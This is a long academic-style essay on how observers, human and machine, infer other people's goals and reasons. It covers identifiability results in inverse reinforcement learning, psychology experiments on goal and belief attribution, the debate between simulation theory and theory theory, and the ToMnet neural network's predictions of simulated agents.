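- She wants to perform each of these actions for its own sake and never looks beyond the next one.

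Observing a person in other places does not help us choose between explanations of her behaviour, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever she does there. Asking her does not help either, because her answer is another action. If she always does what is worst by her own standards, she will also give the answer that serves her worst.

A machine acting on her behalf could go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, there is a reward function by which it falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

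### Why simplicity does not help

Only the first explanation is sensible, and an obvious reason to prefer it is that the others seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function as the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

Running the planner on the reward function, in any pair that fits the woman's behaviour, produces her policy. The shortest program for her policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for such a pair. A few more instructions, which set every reward to zero and make the planner ignore rewards, turn the policy program into the explanation on which she wants nothing. The explanation on which she wants each action for its own sake is almost as easy to construct, so both are among the simplest explanations available. This holds for any "reasonable" programming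 language, meaning one in which such operations take little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than these, and their arguments make this plausible but don't prove it. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of a buyer's behaviour would have to separate this effect from the buyer's liking for chocolate. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, so a particular way of separating mistakes from wants seems to contain information that is not in the policy.

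The explanation that she dislikes her friend and always chooses the worst action does not depend on the conjecture. It comes from reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation, which takes little code. Even so, under the usual simplicity prior each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. But reversing both again restores the sensible explanation, so the sensible one is not guaranteed to be shorter.

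These results concern behaviour alone, and looking inside the agent might reveal more. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is playing very confidently, but Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and be judging her chances by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging her chances by his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. However, the observer would have to know that a variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

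Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that statements about what is cannot establish what ought to be. They infer that people share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong. They do not say what the assumptions are, and they leave finding a minimal set to future work.

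### What remains open when the planner is known

Suppose the observer knows exactly how the woman plans, including how noisy her choices are and how heavily she discounts the future. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would then fit her policy. They assumed that she gains a small bonus for keeping her choices random, which leads to a noisy choice rule like the one with β. Every reward function that fits has this form:

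> f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected value of v in the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action *a* in state *s*, λ is the amount of noise, γ is the discount factor, and *v* describes how good her prospects are in each state. The observer can choose any *v*, and each choice gives a reward function that produces exactly her behaviour. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 rewards to find. The two probabilities in each state add up to 1, so her policy supplies only ten independent numbers, which leaves ten unknowns.

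For example, let γ be 0.9, and suppose boarding alone is worth 7 to the woman and waiting is certain to bring her friend. She may get nothing from waiting itself and 10 from the trip together, or 9 from waiting for her friend and nothing from the trip. Waiting is worth 9 in both cases, so she behaves the same way. Her behaviour shows the total value of waiting and what follows, but not how much of it comes from the wait and how much from the trip.

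Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also allow rewards to depend on what happens after an action, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose the friend turns up with probability 0.9. The woman's reward for waiting may be 10 if her friend arrives and 0 if not, or 0 if her friend arrives and 90 if not. Waiting has an expected reward of 9 in both cases, but in the second she hopes her friend won't come.

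Skalse and Abate show that if the woman really follows one of the two standard noisy choice rules they study, all the reward functions that fit her behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the environment stays the same. A machine that used any of them to advise her about this bus stop would therefore give the same advice. If the observer instead assumes that she always chooses the best action, her behaviour reveals which policies are best but usually not how she would rank the rest.

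More recent work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that the ambiguity remains however rich the data are, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for much more general kinds of states and actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a constraint that selects a single reward function from those that fit. Such a constraint might set the reward for boarding to zero in every state. The constraint gives statisticians a definite quantity to estimate, but the selection is a convention, and the woman's real reward function may be different.

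### Watching in more than one environment

In the example of the trip together, a change in the woman's patience would reveal more. If γ fell to 0.5, a woman who gets 10 from the trip would value waiting at 5 and usually board, while a woman who gets her reward from waiting would still value it at 9 and usually stay. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two agents have the same reward function but different discount rates, or face sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect anyone's choices.

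*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops this approach for two and three environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward will carry over to new environments if the original ones vary enough, even if the observer cannot identify the reward completely.

These are the most encouraging results about inferring rewards, but they require the reward function to stay the same while something else changes. That assumption is reasonable for a robot with a fixed task. It is harder to establish for people, since an impatient person may also want different things from a patient one, and someone's wants may change when she moves to another city. Cao and colleagues also point out that if the two environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the policies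 become large errors in the inferred reward.

Observing several imperfect people can help too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes a known limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and a varied group of demonstrators can rule out many. But someone must supply these limits, and each one is already an assumption about the demonstrator's planner.

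### Small mistakes about the planner

In practice an observer never knows exactly how a person plans. Skalse and Abate therefore also asked which mistakes about the planner are harmless.

The optimality assumption tolerates no error about how the person chooses, while the noisy choice rule with β tolerates some. If the observer has the complete policy and is wrong only about β, all the inferred rewards are off by the same factor, which doesn't change their ranking of policies. But with only one observation of the woman, the conclusion depended heavily on β. If the observer only wants to know which policies are best for her, it is enough that she sometimes takes every action and most often takes the best one.

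Mistakes about the discount rate or the effects of actions are much more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both functions rank all policies alike. They prove that even an arbitrarily small mistake of either kind makes it impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5, which they consider very large. Similarly, an observer who learns a reward function in one environment cannot guarantee that it will be any use in another, even one that differs only slightly.

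An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose the woman gets 10 if her friend arrives and 0 otherwise, and the friend arrives with probability 0.9, so waiting is worth 9 on average. A reward of −990 if the friend arrives and 9,000 if not also averages 9, so it fits her behaviour equally well. If the probability rises to 0.91, waiting is worth 9.1 under the correct reward function but −90.9 under the other.

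Hardly anyone would propose that second function, and a prior favouring small rewards would make it very improbable. Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case, not how often it happens, although they report that most of their analysis still holds when they restrict the reward functions under consideration. They also proved that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but they note that their proof concerns rewards very close to zero, which may be rare. Chan and colleagues (2021) found more moderate results in experiments. Wrong models of human choice led to large errors, but better models reduced them.

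The discount rate is one of the sensitive assumptions, which is still worrying. Standard methods assume that a person discounts each additional period of delay by the same factor. Skalse and Abate cite many behavioural studies suggesting that people don't discount this way, and note that researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging but limited result. It shows that the learned reward carries over about as well as the expert's own performance allows, even if the expert does not choose exactly as the model assumes. The proof requires that some reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour. This allows for an expert who is somewhat noisier than expected, but excludes mistakes that would make the behaviour look like the pursuit of something quite different.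 The proof also excludes experts who never vary their choices.

The inferred reward may give no sign that the model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model still implies a well-defined reward, though not necessarily the agent's own.

### Goals and beliefs for any system

So far the observer has known what the woman believes about her surroundings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) drops this assumption. It examines how much uncertainty about an agent's model of the world remains after observing its behaviour, and which actions the agent might take in new conditions given that uncertainty.

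In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) go further and let goals and beliefs vary together without limit. Their framework is inspired by Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating something as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and goals. An attribution consists of an imagined environment and an event that counts as success there. The environment represents what the system believes, so it need not resemble the real one. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

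They proved that every system, even a thermostat or a coin-tossing machine, has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial, since one can imagine an environment in which nothing the system does affects its chance of success. They also showed that a system's behaviour can be the *only* best way to pursue some attributed goal exactly when that behaviour involves no chance. One can attribute to any such system the belief that the slightest departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. Having goals and beliefs in this sense therefore cannot distinguish agents from other things.

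McGregor and colleagues also show how an attribution changes over time. An attribution that fits now will still fit later if the observer updates the attributed beliefs on what the system has sensed and done, and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. This assumption applies even if the system cannot tell whether it has succeeded, because its next action matters only if it has not. Even a system that has probably succeeded should therefore act as if it has not. An observer who ignored the system's goal would update differently. This method can fail for agents with limited memory.

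The theorems do not show that all attributions are equally good. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework cannot rank attributions, but they suspect that limits on an agent's thinking may provide a way to do so. They also acknowledge that the framework cannot distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances. For example, someone may believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without holding the equivalent belief that the square of their number is 49. This matters for motivating reasons, because a person acts on a consideration as she thinks of it, and only one of several equivalent descriptions may have occurred to her.

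### How this bears on relevance

Most of these theorems take the relevant facts as given. Skalse and Abate remark that an observer generally has to know the sets of states and actions, since a policy is defined in terms of them. Cao and colleagues note that replacing states with features does not significantly change their problem. Even the poker example specifies the cards, Bob's manner and both possible motives. The underdetermination these theorems describe would therefore remain even if someone solved the relevance problem.

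Conversely, determining the woman's rewards for every state in a model would not reveal a debt that no state includes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, warns that when a model omits states, the learned reward can reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints. Skalse and Abate cite a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about a reward function that omits some features a person cares about. Under certain assumptions, a machine that maximises this function can produce arbitrarily bad results for that person.

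*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to measure how much information might be missing by adding an unknown factor to the reward function and calculating how large it must be for the recorded actions to look optimal. A large factor could indicate that something is missing but not what it is, as with a probability reserved for "some other reason". The factor's size is also meaningful only if the researchers have made suitable choices about how it can affect the reward.

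The experiment with social security numbers suggests that some of the assumptions that would remove the underdetermination amount to a partial theory of relevance. If a buyer with high digits offers more for chocolate, an observer could conclude that the digits misled the buyer, or that the buyer likes paying prices close to that number. An observer who calls the offer a mistake is judging that the digits are no reason to pay more, and a general principle to that effect would belong in a theory of relevance.

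There is a good case against this view. An observer can rule out the explanation that the woman always does what is worst by her own standards just by assuming that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Heal granted that people know this much. Assumptions about noise and discounting are similar, since they describe how people choose, regardless of what they care about.

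De Font-Reaulx gives an example of how much can be inferred from a general assumption about planning, that people value things that serve their other values. He has never met a certain cousin of Emmanuel Macron, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from the cousin's probable concern for health and bodily integrity. The inference also requires the ordinary knowledge that scorpions are dangerous, which makes them relevant to that concern but is not part of a theory of mind.

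Armstrong and Mindermann show that people need something beyond observation and a preference for simplicity, but the shared assumptions that meet this need may not be principles. An observer could instead think as the other person does. As simulation theorists would expect, someone who would never treat their own social security number as a reason to pay more may take for granted that the buyer wouldn't either.

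The case against calling these assumptions a theory of relevance is convincing for the assumptions that exclude wildly irrational planners. It is weaker for the ones that separate mistakes from unusual wants, because these seem to depend on the subject. An observer needs to judge that a random number is no reason to pay more for chocolate, but that the number 13 may be a superstitious passenger's reason for letting a bus go by. An observer who gets such cases right has at least part of what a theory of relevance would provide, even if no one could state it as principles.

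A designer who uses a standard noisy planner also has to decide how to treat these cases. If the model includes the buyer's digits as a feature, it will tend to attribute their steady effect on the price to the buyer's preferences. If it leaves them out, their effect will look like noise. Neither version can represent the digits as a source of error unless the designer changes the planner.

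## Experiments on how people infer goals and reasons

Psychologists have tried to identify the assumptions people share about what others want by showing volunteers short scenes and comparing their judgements with models' predictions. Most of the scenes contain only a few things that could matter, which makes the results precise but limits what we can learn from them about relevance.

### Where the figure in the maze is going

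The 2009 maze study by Baker and colleagues had three experiments. In one, 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool watched a dot cross a grid containing three lettered goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The animation stopped before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In another, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot was pursuing at an earlier point. In the last, 23 people watched the dot reach its goal by up to four routes, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

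The researchers compared the average ratings with four models. Three assume that the figure plans its path to a goal. In the first the goal is fixed, in the second it can change, and in the third the figure may make a stop on the way. The fourth assumes no planning, only that the figure wants whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

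| Model | Goal during the movement | Goal in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

People took account of routes that the figure could have taken but did not. At one point in some of the mazes, the figure's latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well. People who had seen it walk round the wall instead of through the gap still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because the gap would have been a short cut to B. The last-move model did not predict this difference, but its correlation in that experiment was still 0.96, because all four models made similar predictions about most of the scenes. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence for a model unless simpler models do clearly worse.

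### The truck that was not there

The 2017 study by Baker and colleagues also tested judgements about beliefs. Participants saw a campus from above, with two parking spots where any of three food trucks might park. In one scene, a hungry student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the nearer spot. He walks past it and round a building, finds the Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked the Mexican truck best and had probably expected to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

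Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes of this kind. The researchers compared their full model with one in which the student always knows where the trucks are, one in which walking takes him no effort, and one that uses only cues from his movement, such as whether he moves towards a truck. In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online learned which of three food carts someone preferred and had to work out from the person's route where the carts were.

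| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement cues matched people's judgements about beliefs almost as well as the full model did. But the researchers had to fit ten weights to the ratings, and another 48 for the carts, whereas the full model has one adjustable number. The full model's advantage is that the same assumptions work for all three kinds of judgement.

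The figure of 0.91 for desires comes mainly from the model distinguishing seven types of scene, such as going straight to the nearest truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings, but those ratings barely varied, so there was little to predict.

### What a close fit leaves out

In both studies, the researchers decided in advance what could matter. The maze instructions gave participants what Baker and colleagues call a hypothesis space of goals. In the truck experiment, the screen showed the area the student could see, and every question concerned the trucks. If the student had turned back because he owed money to the vendor at the Lebanese truck, participants could have recorded this only as a dislike of that truck.

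The researchers also left five of the original 78 truck scenes out of the analysis because the student's path did not fit their assumption of rationality. This is reasonable in a test of a model of rational action. Outside the laboratory, though, a path that makes no sense often prompts an observer to look for an unusual reason.

A close fit between a model's predictions and people's ratings is good evidence that people weigh a given set of considerations in roughly the way the model does, but it is no evidence of how they arrive at that set. Someone who could think of only three possible reasons for walking round a building might give the same ratings as someone who could think of three hundred.

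The maze experiment about future routes comes closer to testing selection, because nothing on the screen marked where the figure might be stopping. Baker and colleagues point out that any path fits infinitely many goals if an observer adds enough stops. Participants added them sparingly. They inferred a stop when the figure made a long detour, and became more confident when it passed through the same square from several starting points. Similarly, a neighbour who often drives a few blocks out of her way to pass the same spot probably has an errand there. But participants had to choose between two routes, one of which went through the possible stop, and this drew their attention to it.

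There is also some evidence that people select the *kind* of explanation. The changing-goal model matched people's judgements best in two of the maze experiments, and the model with stops matched them best in the third. Baker and colleagues also calculated, without using anyone's ratings, which model best explained the figures' movements in each experiment, and it was always the model that best matched people's judgements. Participants may therefore have worked out from the movements what sort of goals the figures had, although the comparison covered only the four kinds of explanation that the researchers had written down.

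### Effort as something that nearly always matters

The truck study shows that adults take effort into account, since the model in which walking takes no effort did much worse than the full model. An observer who ignored the length of the walk would miss how much the student must have hoped to find something better behind the building.

Children seem to reason about effort early. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children as young as five attribute beliefs and desires by assuming that people plan to gain as much as they can with the least effort. Baker and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which infants between six and twelve months old watched shapes move around obstacles. From any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal, the infants could infer what the third was likely to be. Liu (2021) writes that infants in their first year represent the effort actions take, as well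 as goals, physical constraints and what someone can see. She leaves open whether infants combine these into a coherent theory of other people.

"People avoid unnecessary effort" is a good candidate for one of Levin's approximate principles about what matters to people. It applies to almost any action, and people may rely on it before they can talk. It is easiest to apply in a maze, where the effort a route takes can be measured by its length. At the bus stop, the main drawback of boarding may be ten minutes in the company of a creditor. An observer who counts that as a drawback must already have realised that the man on the bus matters.

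### A lamp, a forehead and a blanket

A famous experiment seems to show infants picking out a relevant fact without help. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult turn on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Her hands lay free on the table for some infants and held a blanket around her for others. When the infants were given the lamp a week later, 69% of those who had seen free hands tried using their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen the blanket. All of the infants also used their hands.

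If the adult's hands were free, she must have had some reason to use her head instead, but if she was holding a blanket, her head was simply what she had available. Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants evaluate whether an action is a rational means to its goal under the circumstances. On this interpretation, the infants noticed without being told that occupied hands were relevant to the adult's reason.

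Later work casts doubt on this. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes a replication by researchers in Leipzig, who found that a distraction during the original experiment probably caused the difference. An adult wrapped in a blanket is an unusual sight, and an infant looking at the blanket may pay less attention to what she does with her head. The infants would then have responded to how conspicuous the blanket was, without considering why she used her head.

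Both explanations predict less copying in the blanket group, so the original result doesn't show which is correct. The simpler explanation requires much less of a 14-month-old, which makes the experiment poor evidence that infants can judge relevance. Experiments with adults have the same problem, because an observer who mentions an unusual fact may have understood its importance or may just have noticed it. These two possibilities are easiest to tell apart when the most conspicuous fact in a scene is irrelevant.

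### Goals that no experimenter would have listed

Gareth Wild set himself the goal of parking in every space of a particular supermarket's car park. Anyone who saw him drive past an empty space near the entrance would probably have inferred a different goal. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) mention him in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* as an example of people's inventiveness in setting goals, which they set out to study directly.

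The researchers asked people to explore a simulated room full of toys and invent a single-player game with scoring rules. They removed duplicates, games that were unclear or broke the rules, and some others, which left 98. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The researchers translated each game by hand into a short program that can follow a player's actions and calculate a score.

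The programs contained 126 different structures, such as those for holding an object or throwing it until it lands somewhere. The five most common structures made up nearly half of all occurrences, but exactly half of the structures appeared only once. An observer who knew the common structures would therefore understand much of what players do, but would still keep encountering goals with unfamiliar elements.

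Nobody invented a game about stacking balls or throwing the laptop. An observer can rule out such goals by knowing about balls and laptops, without any special knowledge of minds. This fits Heal's view that people follow others' thoughts by thinking about the same subject matter.

Davidson and colleagues also built a system that creates new games by recombining parts of existing programs. A hundred people rated a selection of games without knowing where they came from. They rated the system's games about as human-like as the real ones if a participant had created a game of a similar type, but rated its more unusual combinations lower. Davidson and colleagues propose that models of goal inference could use such programs in place of a short list of goals. The candidate goals could then include ones that no designer had thought of, provided they could be built from the available parts.

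This would be a real improvement on three lettered squares, but the study tested how people invent goals and did not test whether someone watching a game could work out its rules. The researchers also designed the programming language around the games they had collected. Because it describes toys in a bedroom, it would not help an observer think of a reason such as an unpaid debt. The researchers say it is not obvious how a program could express a goal like doing well in school.

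### Influences that do not look like reasons

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, argued against simulation theory by comparing simulation to testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel. The test can show how a new plane will behave even if the engineer does not understand why, because a good model has the same quirks as the plane. Similarly, if people predict others by simulating them, their predictions should reflect the quirks of human decision making, even quirks they don't know about. If people use a theory instead, they will miss any quirk that the theory leaves out.

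Their best-known example is an office lottery with one-dollar tickets. Some buyers were handed a ticket and others chose one. When the seller later tried to buy the tickets back, the average asking price was $1.96 among people who had been handed a ticket and $8.67 among those who had chosen one. Stich described the situation to several large classes of students, and almost none of them predicted the difference.

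In another experiment, shoppers judged the quality of identical garments laid out in a row. They strongly preferred the ones on the right, but when the experimenters asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all denied it. In other experiments, researchers used false evidence to persuade people that they were good at telling real suicide notes from fakes, then told them the evidence was false. Many went on believing they had the skill, which surprised even psychologists.

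Observers mispredict these cases because they do not see the decisive factor as relevant. The seller's customers may not have seen it as relevant either. Choosing a ticket apparently caused them to ask for more money, but it may not have been one of their reasons for doing so. An observer could therefore fail to predict the price and still be right about someone's motivating reason, such as that she thought she might win.

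The students' answers are weak evidence, since a brief description may not have put them in the buyers' position. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, cite more careful tests. One used two videotapes that were identical except that the buyer chose the ticket in one and was given it in the other. Viewers of the two tapes did not predict different prices. However, Kühberger and colleagues questioned in 1995 whether the original effect could be replicated.

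In an experiment that does not depend on the lottery, Loewenstein and Adler let people examine a mug, then asked them to imagine owning it and name the lowest price at which they would sell. Soon afterwards, they gave each person a mug like it and offered to buy it back. People now wanted more than they had predicted. An observer could hardly be more like the owner or better informed about the situation, so this is strong evidence that imagining a situation does not always reproduce its effects.

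### Heal's restriction and the charge that it is empty

Heal first corrected Stich and Nichols's claim that mistaken beliefs could not distort a simulation. She pointed out that such beliefs could, for example, give the simulation the wrong starting point or make the observer stop searching their memory too soon. Stich and Nichols accepted this, but neither they nor Heal thought it explained the errors in these experiments.

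In her main reply, Heal limits her claim for simulation to cases where one thought leads to another through a rational or intelligible link. Owning a mug does not make it "better as a mug", so the extra attachment is not intelligible in this sense, and we should not expect simulation to predict it. Heal uses "rational" broadly, to include the shortcuts, analogies and habits of thought that people rely on when they are in a hurry.

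Stich and Nichols reply that this standard can be adjusted to fit any experimental result. They compare the mug with a story about Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who share a car to the airport and arrive half an hour late for their separate flights. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. Of the people asked, 96% said Mr Tees would be more upset, and they are probably right. But neither man could have done anything about missing his flight, so it is hard to see why Mr Tees's reaction is more rational than the mug owner's.

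Stich and Nichols make the same point with Linda, a fictional woman who was politically active as a student. Many people judge that she is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true. In informal trials, Stich and Nichols found that observers predict this mistake well. Observers do not predict that people will keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. Heal would have to call the second mistake less intelligible, and Stich and Nichols suspect that her only reason for doing so would be that people fail to predict it.

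The objection succeeds against the restriction as Heal states it. To give the restriction content, she needs a test of intelligibility that does not depend on what observers predict. One possible test is whether the person would offer the factor as a reason. Mr Tees would probably complain that he had missed his flight by only five minutes, whereas the shoppers denied that position had influenced them. This test gives the right result in both cases, and researchers could apply it to new cases before asking observers for predictions. The mug case is harder for the test, because the owner might well say "but it's mine now", and people still underestimate the effect.

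Stich and Nichols prefer to drop rationality from the account. They suggest that some mental processes respond to pretend beliefs and desires while others respond only to real ones, and that experiments will have to establish which are which. They admit that this version does not predict where people will make mistakes. The view that people use a tacit theory does not predict this either, since any mistake can be explained by a gap in the theory.

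Another explanation, from Baker and colleagues' 2017 study, is that people may assume others act rationally even in areas where they do not. This would explain why experiments on irrational choice are so surprising. An observer with a theory of rational action would then make much the same errors as one who can simulate only rational steps. The lottery and mug experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that people can simulate everything, but they do not show that people use a theory.

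### Taking one's own view for granted

Observers also make *egocentric errors*, attributing their own knowledge or preferences to someone else. Stich and Nichols (1992) describe an experiment in which Perner and colleagues showed young children a Smarties box. The children said it contained Smarties, then discovered that it held a pencil. When the experimenters asked what a friend waiting outside would think was in the box, most of the younger children answered wrongly. More than half of those children remembered having expected Smarties themselves, so they had not forgotten their own mistake.

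Other errors go in the opposite direction. In experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, a child and another person saw that a container held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter moved one nut to a bag, out of the child's sight, and told the child about the move. Four-year-olds worked out that the bag contained a chocolate nut, but most said that the other person, who had the same information, did not know what was in the bag.

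Stich and Nichols argue that simulation theory has trouble explaining the children's mistake. The children could make the inference themselves and knew what information the other person had, so a simulation should have given the right answer. They seem instead to have used a rule that people know what they have seen. This is good evidence that four-year-olds sometimes use a simple theory that leaves out something relevant. It does not show how older children get such questions right.

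Adults often have good reason to assume that others share their beliefs. If Nichols wants to predict who Stich thinks would become president after Bill Clinton's death, he can assume that Stich knows about the vice president, even if they have never discussed it. Stich and Nichols point out that someone using a theory would need this default assumption as much as someone using simulation, so egocentric errors in adults are compatible with both accounts. People probably also assume by default that others treat the same things as relevant, and for most passengers at a bus stop that assumption will be right.

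### Testing a claim that is supposed to need no test

Heal claims a priori that following other people's thoughts usually requires thinking about the same subject matter, and much of this claim is not in dispute. If Stich wants to know what answer Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789, the obvious method is to do the sum himself. Stich and Nichols accept that people do this and that it counts as simulation in Heal's broad sense. They regard it as an open question whether people can also run their decision making on beliefs and desires they do not have. People might, for instance, simulate which conclusions someone will draw and then use a theory to predict what that person will do.

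To test whether people predict decisions using the same mental process they use to make them, Stich and Nichols suggest studying people whose own decision making is impaired. If such people could predict others' decisions normally, this would be evidence that the processes differ. Heal could still maintain, as an a priori claim, that nobody can follow an investor's thoughts about interest rates in the usual way without understanding interest rates. But that claim would explain less of how people predict one another.

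Heal's argument about relevance is easier to challenge by experiment, because it assumes that people often cope well when an unusual fact matters. None of these studies measures how often they do. A better test would show observers a film of a real person at a real bus stop, with plenty of background information and no list of answers, and compare their explanations with the reasons the person gives privately. The researchers could also check whether observers who have been in debt themselves are quicker to think of the debt. Simulation theory would predict that they are, though a theory theorist could answer that being in debt had taught them a generalisation. If hardly any observers thought of the debt, Heal would have less success to explain, and a theory made up of a few rough principles might be enough.

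## Robots, neural networks and recommender systems that learn what matters

The volunteers in the maze and food truck experiments had a lifetime's experience of other people, but the researchers had decided what could matter on the screen. A learning system starts without that experience, but with enough recordings of behaviour it might learn which facts people respond to, so that nobody would have to list them in advance. Researchers have tried this with simulated agents, cars and robot arms. Social media companies do something similar on a much larger scale when they use people's clicks to decide which posts to show them.

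### Predicting agents without a stated theory

Inverse planning relies on a designer's account of how beliefs and desires lead to action. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried to do without such an account by training a neural network, the ToMnet, to predict the moves of simulated agents. The network learned any regularities in the agents' behaviour during training. Most tests of machine mindreading now use language models, but the ToMnet is still a clear example of learning from movement alone.

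The agents moved around a grid of 11 by 11 squares containing walls and four coloured objects, and each agent had its own favourite object. The network has three parts:

- The *character net* turns recordings of an agent's earlier episodes into lists of numbers and adds them up. The total summarises how this agent differs from others.
- The *mental state net* combines that summary with the agent's moves so far in the present episode, and produces a summary of the agent's current state.
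- The *prediction net* takes both summaries and the present layout of the grid. It gives probabilities for the agent's next move and for the object it will end up consuming.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three parts together, so each wrong prediction led to small changes in the weights throughout the network. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network has to predict the behaviour of agents it has not encountered before. The researchers call the weights a general theory of mind and the summary of one agent an agent-specific theory. Good predictions alone do not make the weights a tacit theory in Davies's sense.

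The network did learn something about what mattered to each agent. In one experiment, most agents lost 0.01 points per step, but a fifth lost 0.5, which made distant objects hardly worth fetching. A single earlier episode was often enough to tell the two kinds apart. If an agent had gone a long way to reach an orange object, the network predicted that it would head for orange again from any starting point. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network predicted that it would usually do so again. People similarly infer that a passenger who lets three buses go and boards the fourth wanted that particular bus.

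The ToMnet also separated agents that had no memory and could see only nearby squares into two groups that the researchers had not known about. When the researchers compared the network's predictions for the two groups, they found that both explored by following walls, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Training had picked out this difference without a designer specifying it, but the difference was in how the agents moved, and the recordings already contained everything needed to detect it.

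### A false belief or a short distance?

Rabinowitz and colleagues then built a version of the test in which Maxi's mother moves his chocolate. Their agent could see two squares in each direction. It passed its favourite object, which was blue, on the way to a star it had to reach first. When it arrived at the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the agent could see the blue object's old position, the swap made it much less likely to turn back towards that position. If it couldn't, it behaved as though nothing had changed.

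ToMnet received the whole grid, including swaps that the agent could not see. It still predicted that the agent would go back after an unseen swap, although its predictions changed more gradually with distance than the agents' behaviour did. The results were much the same when the training episodes contained no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that a grasp of false beliefs can arise just from observing competent agents with a limited view.

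In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) list this test among several that a network might pass by a *shortcut*, a simple rule that gives the right answers without the ability the researchers meant to test. Their example is an experiment that some of them had run, in which a subordinate agent learned to leave food alone when a dominant agent could see it. The subordinate only needed to combine the dominant agent's position and direction with the food's position, although its behaviour looks like taking another's perspective.

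The distance between the agent and the objects might have been enough for the ToMnet to make its predictions. A network that had learned only that distant squares rarely affect an agent's next step would also predict no reaction to a distant swap. Such a rule would explain why the network did not need swaps in its training data. The ToMnet's predictions cannot show whether it used a shortcut, and Aru and colleagues do not claim that it did. They recommend finding the component that seems to represent another agent's mind, removing it, and checking whether the network can still do the task.

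A rule based on distance works for agents that can see only two squares. But at the bus stop, the friend matters from several streets away because she has sent a text, while a stranger standing beside the woman may not matter at all. Aru and colleagues point out that people also use shortcuts, especially when they are busy with something else. A system that uses a shortcut may therefore still be able to read minds, but the shortcut can make it poor at recognising when a fact stops being relevant.

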